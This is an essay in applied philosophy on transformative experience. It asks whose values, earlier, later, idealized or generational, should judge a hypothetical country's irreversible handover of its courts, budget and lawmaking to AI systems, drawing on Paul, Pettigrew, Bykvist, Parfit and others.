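# Whose judgment counts when a change alters people's values: standpoints for assessing a handover of control to AI

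## From which standpoints can a change in people's values be judged?

Some decisions change what the people who make them care about. A man who never much wanted children becomes a father, and within a year his daughter matters to him more than anything he gave up for her. He would have called the decision a poor one before the birth, but now he would call it the best he ever made. Much of the current discussion of such cases goes back to two works. Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about "big decisions" in 2006, and in 2014 the philosopher L. A. Paul gave the name "transformative experience" to an experience that both teaches a person what she could not have known without it and changes her core preferences. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew then asked which values people should consult when their choice will itself alter those values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a 2021 post on the blog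 Open for Debate, he adds that governments face the same puzzle when they intervene in people's lives, as do societies that try to shape humanity's far future.

Whole countries go through changes of this kind. According to *Can We Make Rational Decisions to Transition to Justice?*, citizens who move from autocracy to democracy are like first-time parents in that they cannot know from past experience what the new life will be like, or whether they will value it. A society that considers handing important decisions to AI systems faces the same problem if living under that arrangement would change what its people want.

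### A country that votes on a handover

Suppose a country must decide whether to hand its budget, courts and lawmaking to AI systems for thirty years. If it keeps control, its people's values stay the same. If it hands over control, then after ten years its people come to care less about taking part in public decisions and more about, say, quick and even-handed results. The scores below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

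| Invented scores, 0 to 100 | Keep control | Hand over control |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier values (at the vote) | 60 | 40 |
| Later values (from year ten, if the handover goes ahead) | 30 | 80 |

Each score covers the full thirty years. Keeping control scores 20 points higher by the earlier values, and handing over scores 50 points higher by the later values. People who hold the earlier values and people who hold the later ones could still agree on the facts. A voter today and the same woman in year twelve could agree on every tax rate and verdict the AI systems would produce, but disagree about whether that is a good way for a country to live.

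Whichever way the vote goes, the country ends up content with it. If people keep control, they also keep the values by which they rank that option first. If they hand it over, they rank the new arrangement second for ten years and first for the next twenty. Lawyers and policymakers can judge an intervention in people's lives by whether it leaves those people better off in their own view. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same pattern with this test, which gives no unique answer for life-changing choices because people might be happy either way.

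Changing values can also produce the opposite result, where a person regrets whichever option she chooses. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Cheragh, who is wondering whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above what the novel could meet, so she would regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will regret not writing a novel she knows would have met them.

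The invented country is simpler than any real one. Its people all agree with one another at the vote and again in year ten, whereas a real population would be divided both times. Its values also stay the same if it keeps control, although Pettigrew counts slow shifts in the surrounding culture among the ordinary causes of changing values, and thirty years is long enough for a culture to shift.

### What counts as handing over control

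A handover of control to AI is a hard-to-undo transfer of consequential decisions from people to AI systems. People already cede control in smaller ways. *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) lists self-driving cars, the algorithms that choose what people see online, and systems that coordinate city traffic. Someone who dislikes a feed can close the app, but the invented country could not reverse its handover as easily. The powers it gives up include lawmaking, and therefore the power to repeal the handover, unless voters reserve it.

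A country can also hand control to AI without a vote. A finance ministry might use an AI system for forecasts, then for first drafts of the budget, then sign the drafts unread, until nobody on its staff could write a budget without it. "Gradual disempowerment" is the term for this step-by-step loss of human influence when it spreads through the economy, culture and government. People's values may also change as they rely more on AI, since AI assistants can influence what their users value through repeated use, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026).

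The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as changing people in a similarly gradual way. No single coffee or dinner transforms anyone, yet a person looking back over decades with a partner finds that her preferences and plans have changed. Gradual reliance on AI makes "before" and "after" harder to compare because the change has no date. In the finance ministry, "before" could mean the last year in which officials wrote the budget or the last year in which they read it. This report uses the thirty-year vote as its running case mainly because it avoids that problem.

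### Preferences, values and utility

Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), treat a preference as a state of mind that guides choice. Many economists instead define preference by behaviour, so that someone prefers hiking to films if she never picks the film when both are on offer. The first definition works better for a handover. Once AI systems set the budget, citizens no longer choose between budgets, so their behaviour would not show which budget they want, or whether they want to be choosing at all.

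Values, such as tradition and achievement, are broader than preferences. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, by Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, describes them as general beliefs about which ends and ways of behaving are desirable, which each person ranks by importance. A citizen who ranks independence highly may prefer elected judges, local budgets and a paper ballot, all for that reason.

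Preferences can change because people learn something. A voter who hears that AI-run courts would clear the backlog of cases may switch sides while still wanting prompt justice. What she wants may also change, so that she no longer cares whether a human being hears her case. Strohmaier and Messerli call this second kind of change fundamental, and they acknowledge a sceptical view on which it never happens and only people's information changes. If the sceptics were right, the later scores might be better-informed versions of the earlier ones, and the country's problem would only be one of forecasting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes the opposing view that when a change in values does not come from learning or reasoning, the later preferences are in no sense more informed or more rational than the earlier ones. The invented case concerns a change of that kind.

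Utility is a number for how highly an outcome ranks on a given set of values. In the standard theory of rational choice, which Pettigrew sets out, a person rates each option a by the formula

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

and picks the option with the highest rating. Here s runs over the ways things might turn out, P(s | a) is how likely the person thinks each of them is on the supposition that she chooses a, and U(a, s) is the utility to her of choosing a and having things turn out that way. The table leaves chance out, so each V is simply a score from the table. The trouble lies in U. The formula has room for one utility function, the country has two, and nothing in the formula picks between them.

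The scores also support fewer comparisons than they seem to. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit by multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Likewise, the score of 80 for handing over on the later values does not mean that people then like it twice as much as they did on the earlier values, where it scores 40. With only two options, a row shows only which one ranks higher, so 99 and 1 would represent the earlier values as faithfully as 60 and 40 do. Comparing the 50-point gap in the lower row with the 20-point gap in the upper one requires the further assumption that both rows use a common scale, and anyone who wants to add or average the rows has to defend that assumption.

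The best evidence on whether people's values would change as much as the table supposes concerns individuals. Bardi and colleagues followed three groups who had chosen a major change: police recruits in training, students of psychology and of business, and Poles who moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited the new setting early on, which suggests that they had chosen it partly for that reason. The clearest further shift towards the new setting's values was among the migrants, whose work, friends, home, language and public services had all changed at once.

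Even among migrants, the shift in values may fade. *The New State That We Are Building*, a study of authoritarian attitudes, reports that in one of the two longitudinal studies of migrants, values had returned to their starting point at a two-year follow-up. A handover of the budget and the courts would leave people with the same language, family and friends, so on this evidence it might change values less than emigration does. But it would last thirty years, far longer than these studies ran. The change after ten years is therefore an assumption plausible enough to reason from, not a prediction.

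### Four standpoints

The before-the-change (ex ante) standpoint judges a change by the values people hold before it happens. For the country, this standpoint uses the upper row, 60 against 40, and leads to a vote to keep control.

The after-the-change standpoint, or ex post standpoint, judges a change by the values people hold once it has happened. In the table, this is the lower row, which favors a vote to hand over control. Jeff Sebo and L. A. Paul use the same Latin labels in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021), where a future parent has an ex ante self and an ex post self whose preferences may differ. An oddity not shown in the table is that voters who take the ex post standpoint are judging by values that nobody will ever come to hold if the country keeps control.

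From the idealized-observer standpoint, the right judgment is the one that someone better informed and more reflective than any actual person would make. This observer would know how both thirty-year courses turn out, would have imagined living through each, and would have considered the matter without haste or bias. The table has no row for her, and her scores cannot be worked out from the two rows it has, because she might agree with the voters, agree with their later selves, or score the courses differently from both.

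The cross-generational standpoint compares the values of earlier people with those of later people who never lived without the change. By the last year of the handover, a twenty-five-year-old citizen has never known any other courts or budget. She may score the two courses at 30 and 80, as her grandmother now does, but her grandmother once thought otherwise. The granddaughter never held a different view, so she disagrees only with other people, some of them dead, who voted before she was born.

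### Knowing more and having the say

In cases like these, people can easily confuse the question of who knows more about how a choice will turn out with the question of whose values should have authority over it, meaning whose values the decision ought to follow. Answering one does not settle the other.

A woman in Warsaw is thinking of following her older sister, who moved to Britain five years ago. The older sister clearly knows more about rents, winters and how long it takes to make friends there, and the younger would be foolish to ignore her. Over those five years, the older sister has also come to value independence more than living close to their parents, while the younger still cares more about living close to them. The older sister's knowledge of Britain does not prove that her values should decide whether the younger moves. The younger sister could have every right to decide by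 her own values and still know far too little about Britain to decide well.

The questions are harder to separate when they concern one person instead of two sisters. The woman who has emigrated knows more than she did and also wants different things, and both changes came from the same five years. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science nevertheless lists two separate obstacles to choosing a transformative experience. People do not know what the experience will be like, and it will change how they value things. The legal test that Paul and Sunstein examine also mixes questions of knowledge and authority. One reason to defer to people's own judgment of their lives is respect for it, which concerns authority. Another is that people are uniquely placed to know whether their choices made them better off, which concerns knowledge.

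The political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from being right to having a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with Bryan Caplan over whether economists should get more votes, he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, he argues, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism was true. The reasoning is no better when applied to economists. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but holds that this leaves completely open who should rule. He allows expertise to justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken.

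Estlund is writing about some people ruling others, so applying his point to one person at two times takes an extra step. Pettigrew offers a version of that step by treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, in which the current self decides for the rest and will soon pass that power on. On this view, the later self's fuller experience does not automatically entitle her to overrule the earlier self, and the earlier self's power to decide does not show that only her values count.

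In the invented country, the choice falls to the voters whichever standpoint is correct. The standpoints disagree about whose values the voters should go by when they make it. Suppose a neighbouring country handed its courts over to AI fifteen years ago. Its citizens can tell the voters how long cases take, how often appeals succeed and whether the verdicts are even-handed. They can also say that they would never go back, but the voters still have to decide what to make of that, given that the neighbours' values changed over those years.

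## Can people know what a transformative change is worth before they undergo it?

The table for the invented country gave its voters four scores, but real voters would have to work these out themselves. Two of the scores rate thirty years under AI systems, and none of the voters has lived through anything like that. L. A. Paul argues that for some changes, a person cannot work out such a score beforehand, however carefully she thinks.

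### The rule and the missing number

The expected-utility rule is easiest to follow in a small decision. A woman in a new city can eat at a pizzeria she knows, which she scores at 6, or at a shellfish restaurant. She has never tried shellfish. She gives a good shellfish dinner 10 and an allergic reaction −100. Roughly 3 percent of people react, according to the Zurich philosopher Daniel Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, who uses shellfish as an example (the scores here are invented). She multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results:

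0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × (−100) = 9.7 − 3.0 = 6.7

That is more than 6, so she should have the shellfish. If she scored the reaction at −150, the sum would be 5.2 and she should have the pizza.

The woman's figures can be rough, since Villiger allows a rational chooser some approximation and even some mistaken beliefs. But she needs a score for every outcome, and Paul would question the 10 because she has never tasted shellfish and so may have no basis for scoring the taste.

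Paul gives a higher-stakes example in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. A person gets one chance to become a vampire, through a painless, irreversible bite. Her friends, whose lives and interests were much like hers, have all accepted. They drink the blood of cows and chickens, they would never go back, and they tell her that a mere human cannot understand what it is like. She can't compare the two lives because she knows only one of them. Paul also thinks relying on the friends alone is suspect, because they now have vampires' preferences.

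In a talk for the website Edge, Paul distinguishes two kinds of change that the vampire's bite combines. Someone who has never eaten durian cannot choose between it and pineapple by taste. Chefs disagree about the fruit, and descriptions such as vanilla ice cream eaten beside a sewer don't convey the flavour. Paul calls the first mouthful an epistemic transformation, because it teaches the eater something he could learn only by tasting. It doesn't change the rest of his life, so he may as well toss a coin. A man deaf from birth, whose life is built around the Deaf community, faces both an epistemic transformation and a personal one, a change in his core preferences, when he considers a cochlear implant. He cannot know what hearing is like, and hearing may change much of that life.

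Paul's argument can be set out in five steps.

1. A rational chooser ranks her options by expected value, so she needs a value for every outcome.
2. In large personal decisions, such as whether to have a child, a central part of an outcome's value lies in what it will be like for her to live it. Paul calls this its subjective value.
3. She can assess subjective value only by imagining herself in the outcome, and she can imagine only kinds of experience she has already had.
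4. A transformative experience is of a kind she has not had, so she has no value to enter for it and cannot rank her options.
5. The experience may also change her core preferences in ways she cannot predict. Even if she had a value for every outcome, she would still have to choose between her present preferences and her later ones.

By the same argument, a woman who cannot judge what motherhood would be worth to her cannot rationally decline it either, at least if she decides by what her life would be like. Economists who define preference by behaviour avoid this problem, as Villiger (2024) explains in a survey of the debate. On their view, a couple's decision to have a child is rational as long as it is consistent with their other choices. An observer can use this test to classify the decision afterwards, but it doesn't help the couple make it.

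### Choosing whether to find out

Paul's own solution is for the chooser to ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she will become, rather than how good parenthood will be. Paul calls this discovery revelation. The chooser values it for its own sake, whether her life as a parent turns out well or badly, so she doesn't need to estimate how good that life will be.

Krister Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, grants that wanting to know what an experience is like can be a good reason to try durian, because only a taste is at stake. He finds this reason much less convincing for becoming a parent or going to war. A man who said he had enlisted to find out how fighting felt would sound frivolous, partly because the war might be unjust.

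Bykvist also asks how the chooser could know what the discovery is worth. If its value lies in how discovering feels, she hasn't had that feeling either. He says that discovering what Vegemite is like felt quite different from discovering what parenthood is like. The value might lie instead in a wider range of experience, however it feels. But Paul holds that an unknown subjective value can be good or bad enough to swamp everything the chooser knows. According to Villiger's 2024 survey, Paul has not explained why it would not swamp the value of discovery as well. The value of discovery is also no help to someone choosing between two transformative options, such as emigrating and having a child, because each offers a discovery.

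A voter could ask whether she wants to find out what sort of citizen she would become under AI-run courts, but her vote would help impose that discovery on people who do not want it.

### Asking those who have changed

Most critics think people can estimate the missing score in advance. Bykvist suggests that a prospective parent look at statistics about people like herself and then ask parents she trusts how having children affected them, and why. She won't learn for certain how happy she will be, but she can form a reasonable expectation. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa offer a simpler case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. If everyone who looks into a box has a good experience, looking in seems perfectly rational, even though nobody can describe the experience.

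Paul accepts such evidence but thinks it is limited, because parents' experiences vary widely and data on a large group do not show how a particular person will respond. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives a precise version of this worry. Suppose that half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural does not know that her own chance is one half. With a transformative experience, she may not even know which of her traits affect how she will respond.

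Paul also objects on grounds of authenticity, meaning that choosers should assign the values in such decisions themselves. In her example, Sally has always believed that a child would make her happy, but she decides against having one purely because research suggests that childless people fare better. Paul calls this bizarre and says that Sally gives up autonomy for the sake of rationality. Bykvist replies that Sally wanted a child because she expected it to make her happy, and that she acted on the same wish for happiness once she had better information. On his view, she would lose autonomy only if she had no preference of her own and let a social scientist decide for her. His reading of Sally's case seems right.

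According to Villiger's 2024 survey, Paul now accepts that testimony can sometimes support a rational choice, though she generally finds the resulting loss of authenticity unacceptable. She makes an exception where science predicts the subjective value of an outcome very accurately. For example, a person can refuse heroin both rationally and authentically without being able to imagine taking it. Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about how good the evidence must be before it can replace imagination.

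Some critics think that people have more relevant experience than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman gives the example of people who have cared for a much younger sibling almost as a parent would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that such people may already have had the transforming experience, so parenthood would not be transformative for them. This defends Paul's argument, but the argument then covers fewer people. In a meta-analysis cited in Villiger's 2024 survey, Mathony and Messerli found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. That is evidence against a special barrier to predicting transformative outcomes, although people might be bad at predicting both.

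### Putting odds on the unknown score

Perhaps the chooser can decide without knowing an outcome's score. Bykvist argues that she can assign probabilities to several scores that the outcome might have. Suppose a woman scores a childless life at 50 and thinks parenthood has a 70 percent chance of being worth 80 to her and a 30 percent chance of being worth 10. Parenthood's expected value is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59, so maximising expected value favours having a child. She can work this out without knowing how either life would feel.

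Paul answers that the woman has no sound basis for the 70 and the 30. Bykvist replies that some information is better than none, and his argument is stronger than Paul's for parenthood, where information is plentiful. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, consider a more basic doubt about whether people have any preferences on which to base a decision.

Bykvist acknowledges a limit of the method when he sets aside changes to fundamental preferences. The 80 and the 10 are scores the woman would give after becoming a mother. If motherhood changes what she values, her calculation predicts her later values but doesn't determine how much they should count against her present ones. Pettigrew's proposal to take a weighted average is one way to decide that.

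The gap between present and future preferences hardly matters for tastes. Bykvist loves fermented cabbage, but he wants to eat it in future only if he still loves it then. But he wants to be honest in future even if he no longer cares about honesty, because honesty is one of his ideals. A citizen's wish to take part in public decisions could be a taste or an ideal, and she cannot determine which from any set of probabilities.

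### Choosing on other grounds

People might also decide well without being able to put a value on the experience itself, because they have other reasons to go on. Bykvist imagines a man whose crystal ball shows how happy parenthood would make him, how it would affect his career and how happy the child would be. If the man still couldn't assess parenthood because he didn't know exactly how it would feel, Bykvist would call him a "texture fetishist", and he thinks such people are rare.

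Paul agrees that other considerations can settle some cases, such as that of a king who needs an heir. But she claims that people in affluent Western societies put what their lives will be like at the centre of choices such as parenthood. Reuter and Messerli (2018) tested this claim in *Transformative Decisions*. They first asked how much weight the unknown feel of an outcome must carry to block a decision. In their example, a woman gives 40 percent of the weight to whether her partner wants a child, 35 percent to money and 25 percent to what parenthood will be like. Her partner is keen to have a child, and money favours neither option.

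Having a child: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575

Not having one: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

If the feel of parenthood counted entirely against having a child, it would raise the lower figure by 0.25, to 0.425, which would still be the lower of the two. She can therefore choose without knowing what parenthood feels like. The unknown factor is certain to prevent a ranking only if it carries at least half of the total weight.

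Reuter and Messerli then asked 53 childless people online to imagine deciding whether to have a child and to rate the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10. Imagining how parenthood would feel received an average rating of 7.68, slightly below the partner's view, cost and consistency with life goals, but the differences among these four were not significant. It made up 17 percent of the total weight. The researchers also modeled cases in which each of the other considerations counted wholly for or wholly against having a child. On average, participants could choose rationally in about 65 percent of the possible combinations.

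The 17 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because six equally important considerations would each get about 17 percent. Someone who rated the feel of parenthood at 10 would have given it at least half the weight only if their ratings for the other five totaled 10 or less. Paul also understands subjective value broadly, as the value of lived experience, so some of the other considerations may count as subjective value. Still, the arithmetic does not depend on the survey, and a person with strong enough reasons of other kinds does not need the missing score.

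Citizens voting on AI-run courts can ask how often the courts would convict innocent people, whether a losing party could appeal and whether anyone could remove a bad judge. How it feels to live under these courts probably matters less to a voter than the experience of parenthood does to a parent. But a change of values can also affect how much people care about the answers to these questions. People who come to care less about public participation will worry less about whether anyone can remove a judge. According to Villiger's 2024 survey, philosophers have paid little attention to how transformative experiences affect moral values.

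### Opting, converting and drifting

In Paul's cases, the chooser knows that she faces a momentous decision. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already distinguished such people from others who change their lives without realizing that they are making a decision, or without realizing how much it will change them. Her mid-1980s essay *Opting* compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. She calls the very large decisions "opting".

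Opting irreversibly changes a person's core beliefs and desires. The person knows this and believes she has a real choice between viable options. The option she rejects stays with her as what Ullmann-Margalit calls a shadow presence. Someone who became a concert pianist instead of a mathematician may judge her life partly by the career she gave up. Another example is Edward VIII, who left the throne for the woman he loved.

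Converts know that their lives are about to change, but they feel that they have no choice, and they usually come to see their old lives as wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live among the peasants. Drifters do not realize that the step they are taking is important and will change them for good. An observer may be unable to tell these cases apart, since they differ in how the person sees the situation. Ullmann-Margalit considers Heinrich Heine's conversion to Christianity, which he undertook to clear an obstacle from his career, closer to an ordinary decision.

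The distinction can be stretched to cover groups. The country that holds the thirty-year vote opts. The finance ministry that ends up signing budgets unread has drifted. Leaders who hand over control because they think AI will eventually run everything and refusing is pointless come closer to converting. Paul's question about what the change is worth comes up naturally only when people opt. The ministry never asked it and has no rejected option to look back on.

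Correctly predicting how a change will alter someone does not settle whether their later contentment should count in judging it. Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) mentions a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had them. He finally had a child, became boring as he had predicted, and was happy. She asks who is to judge whether he chose rightly.

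### A society with nobody to ask

Ullmann-Margalit limits her account to personal decisions. She excludes decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. Paul also writes about personal choices. Some of Paul's argument gets weaker when applied to a whole country, and some gets stronger.

The worry about authenticity is much weaker when voters choose courts for everybody, because they have good reason to use impersonal evidence. A legislator who ignored the evidence on wrongful convictions and voted by imagining how the new courts would feel to him would be doing his job badly.

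The voters may have very little evidence from others who have already made the change. Marriage is rare in any one life but common across a population, as Ullmann-Margalit points out, and much the same holds for parenthood. Countries leaving autocracy can study earlier transitions, but the first country to hand its courts, budget and lawmaking to AI would have no earlier case. In the invented example, a neighbouring country went first. Without it, the voters would have no testimony or statistics, and any probabilities they wrote down would be guesses. Paul's answer to Bykvist, that the chooser has no sound basis for her odds, is weak for parenthood but strong here. Even with the neighbour, the voters would have only one case, and they could not be sure that their country resembles it in the ways that matter.

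A society can, however, try a change in one part of itself first. A single province could hand over its courts for five years, and its people, who share the voters' language and history, could report back. Voters would learn a good deal about delays and verdicts but less about values, which in the invented case change only after ten years. The province could also take its courts back, while the country is voting on a handover it could not reverse.

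### Asking an AI system

A country with no precedent might ask an AI system for a forecast. Villiger thinks AI is useful for ordinary choices but argues that it cannot make transformative choices rational. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems are free of bias and draw correct conclusions from whatever data exist. His main objection is that the relevant data do not exist.

Utility scales are as arbitrary as temperature scales. Even if a system recorded how much utility a million people got from parenthood, a childless woman couldn't interpret one parent's score of 80 unless her scale and the parent's shared two known points. Villiger sees no such shared points. Ratings in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", are easier to collect, but the steps between them may be unequal, people may use the words differently, and liking is only one part of an outcome's value.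 Streaming services avoid scores by inferring preferences from what people choose. That wouldn't help here, because people facing a transformative choice don't know which option is best for them, so their choices don't reveal it.

Villiger argues that even a personalized system would have to predict what parenthood is worth to someone either from other people's values about parenthood or from her own values about something else. Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed a personalized system for patients who cannot decide for themselves, which would draw on a patient's own emails and posts as well as data about similar people. Villiger imagines using it to advise on parenthood by counting the baby videos someone watches. The system can't predict anything from the count without a generalization, such as that people who watch more of these videos value parenthood more, and that generalization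 comes from other people's lives. It could instead generalize from her own past, where she may usually have gotten more out of options she had written about warmly, but those were not choices about parenthood. Some researchers suggest a digital twin, a chatbot trained on her personal data and then altered as parenthood might alter her. It would only imitate a parent, and Villiger doubts that it would teach her more than a real parent who used to be like her.

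The dilemma about whose values the prediction uses seems less damaging than Villiger claims. He accepts that rational choosers can have rough beliefs, and evidence about similar people is good enough for Bykvist's prospective parent. A system that sorted this evidence better than she could would help her in the same way, unless we insist, as Paul does, that the values must be her own. The lack of data is a much bigger problem for the first country to hand over control, because there are no similar countries to learn from. Its voters would also be asking an AI system whether to give power to AI systems, and might find it hard to check whether its advice was biased.

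Villiger's last objection would hold even if an AI system could accurately predict what an outcome will be worth and how people's values will shift. How much weight present and future preferences should get is a normative question, which no prediction can answer. The man who feared becoming a boring parent faced this question even though he already had an accurate forecast.

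## Should the values held before the change decide?

The man who feared becoming a boring parent knew that he would be content, but he still had to decide whether that mattered. From the before-the-change standpoint, it need not matter, because he is choosing by his current values, and by those a dull, happy life is worse than the one he already leads.

The simplest argument for this standpoint is that people can only choose using the values they have. A voter can take into account what she expects to want in year twelve, but only because she already cares about satisfying her later self. In that sense present values always decide. But a voter who cares above all about her own later satisfaction would vote to hand over control, and she would be acting on her present values as much as a neighbour who votes against it. The standpoint therefore depends on a stronger claim, that voters should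 go by what they now value in courts and lawmaking, even if they expect to feel differently later.

### Acting on who one is

The philosopher Paddy McQueen defends something close to this stronger claim in *Choosing to be changed*. His argument relies on practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles that a person endorses when she reflects on them. In one example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is thinking of volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what the work will be like or how it will change her. But she knows that she is a doctor and that helping people in need matters to her, and this gives her a reason to go however the experience feels. Similarly, someone might miss a football match to sit with a bereaved friend because that is what a good friend does, without comparing how enjoyable the two evenings would be.

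One objection is that Syria may change what Julia values. McQueen asks why this should matter to Julia now, when she can neither predict nor control the change. It would matter if she were choosing based on how the outcome will feel to her later self. But if she wants to act with integrity, so that her conduct expresses what is important to her, she can choose without knowing what her later self will think.

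This reply suits Julia better than it suits the voters in the invented country, who can predict from the lower row of the table how their values will change. If they ignore that row, they set aside something they know, and McQueen's argument doesn't justify doing so.

Another part of McQueen's account applies more easily to a handover of control to AI. McQueen thinks that people who make transformative choices should be able to justify them to those affected, and that "I wanted to find out what it would be like" is a poor answer to a spouse who asks "Why did you marry me?" A voter who says she values elected judges gives her fellow citizens a reason they can examine and perhaps share. If she says she expects to approve of AI-run courts once she has lived under them, she gives very little reason to a citizen who doesn't want to be changed.

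Practical identity cannot always settle a choice. McQueen accepts that it cannot guide a recruit like Bykvist's, who only wants to learn what battle is like, or someone torn between family life and solitary travel. Many voters would be torn too, because they value both taking part in public decisions and getting a verdict before the witnesses die.

### The Russian who bound his older self

Julia takes no precautions against her later values, but Derek Parfit describes a man who does. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals,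 she is to regard her husband as "his corrupted later self". His ideals do fade, and after he inherits he asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

Ordinarily, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. The wife thinks that the man who received her promise no longer exists, so nobody can release her. *Persons and Promises* (2016), a retelling of the case on the website Futility Closet, presents the difficulty as a question of whether a promise attaches to a person or to a self.

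The case shows that a man can regard some of his values as so much a part of him that losing them seems more like dying than changing his mind. It also shows that someone else may have a reason to honour those values after he has lost them. It does not show that earlier values should take priority because they are earlier. Readers probably side with the young man partly because giving land to peasants is generous. If he had been a harsh landlord who made his wife promise never to let him forgive a peasant's debt, and he had softened with age, most people would want her to break the promise.

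Parfit's view of persons also weakens the young man's claim to bind his older self. On this view, a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, which can be stronger or weaker. Parfit (1973) had already argued that past commitments bind the later self less when these connections weaken. If the older man is almost a different person, the young man is in effect giving away somebody else's land. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), a paper in *Analysis*, argues that the example is more complex than Parfit envisages and that living in his world might be far more difficult than he allows. Doctors face a version of the wife's problem with advance directives, in which patients set out wishes for a time when they can no longer decide.

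### Desires that have gone

The wife's promise gives her a reason that remains after her husband loses his ideals. Parfit separately asks whether a desire can still give someone reasons after they have lost it. A taste, such as Bykvist's for fermented cabbage, gives none once it is gone. The harder cases are desires like Bykvist's wish to be honest, which doesn't depend on his still caring about honesty. Similarly, a boy may want to be a poet whatever he comes to want later. Most people would say that if he wanted this for years but no longer wants it at all, he has no reason to write poems. Richard Brandt gives the example of a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. It would be silly for him to ride it at fifty just because he wanted to as a boy.

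Parfit uses such cases to argue against the view that a rational person must give her desires equal weight no matter when she has them. That view implies that the fifty-year-old has a reason to ride. Anyone who rejects it for past desires needs a further argument for giving future desires full weight in the present.

If people need to count only the wants they have now, that supports judging by the earlier values at the time of the vote but counts against it afterwards. If voters may ignore wants they don't have yet, citizens in year twelve may ignore wants they no longer have. A woman who has stopped caring about elected judges then has no reason to bring them back for her old self's sake. She might come to suspect that she has lost something worth caring about, which would be a reason to bring them back, but that reason would come from what she thinks in year twelve.

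### Refusing to become something else

The fact that people will be glad of a change once it has happened may not be a good reason to go ahead, because the change itself could cause the gladness. Suppose a pill made everyone who took it glad to have taken it, whatever else it did to them. Someone deciding whether to take it could learn nothing about its other effects from their gladness. Nicholas Agar makes a similar point in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with emotionless duplicates. The duplicates assure the remaining humans that they too will be content, but the humans still have good reason to run.

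Agar argues against radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond what is now possible, for example by extending lives to a thousand years. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences and ways of living are properly valuable to members of one species but not another. Humans value friendships, families and achievements of a human kind. Radically enhanced beings might look down on these things and be right to do so by their own standards, but that gives present humans no reason to give them up. Agar accepts more modest enhancement, so he doesn't claim that people should never let their values change.

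Nick Bostrom had already offered an answer to this kind of argument in his essay *Transhumanist Values*, written in the early 2000s. He borrows David Lewis's theory that something is a value for a person if she would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A person may therefore already have values she has never noticed. A man who has heard music only through a wall may have no interest in string quartets, yet already be disposed to love them if he heard one properly. Bostrom suggests that some goods of a radically enhanced life may be like this. Exploring them need not mean abandoning present human values, because they might already be among those values.

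Bostrom's argument shows only that present values may extend to these goods, and a person who lacks the faculties to appreciate them cannot easily tell whether hers do. Becoming perfectly acquainted with an enhanced life might also change her so much that any approval would already come from her later self. Yet Bostrom does expose an ambiguity in the before-the-change standpoint. A voter may rank human courts first today and also care deeply about even-handed justice. If AI-run courts were much more even-handed, her present values could favour the handover even though her present ranking doesn't. Her vote should then depend on whether the 60 and 40 in the table reflect a well-informed view of her own values or only a first impression.

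### Keeping what already has value

G. A. Cohen's argument concerns valuable things more than the people who judge them. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), Cohen, a socialist, defended a bias in favour of existing things that have value. He argued that people who value something have reason to keep that very thing, not just to maintain the total amount of value in the world. On his view, someone who would trade a valuable thing for a slightly better one doesn't really value it. A woman who loves an old friend, for example, wouldn't trade him for a slightly wittier one.

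Suppose voters came to think that, by their present values, AI-run courts scored 63 and the existing courts 60. A voter who simply maximises value would switch. A voter who shares Cohen's bias might not, because the switch would destroy an institution she values for itself, and a gain of three points might not make up for that. She might switch for a gain of thirty points, since other reasons can outweigh the bias.

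Cohen didn't extend his conservatism to injustice. On his account, courts that regularly convict innocent people have no claim to survive, however old they are. People who live after a change can also use his argument. After twenty-five years, AI-run courts might themselves have become an existing thing that citizens value.

### How well people foresee their own change

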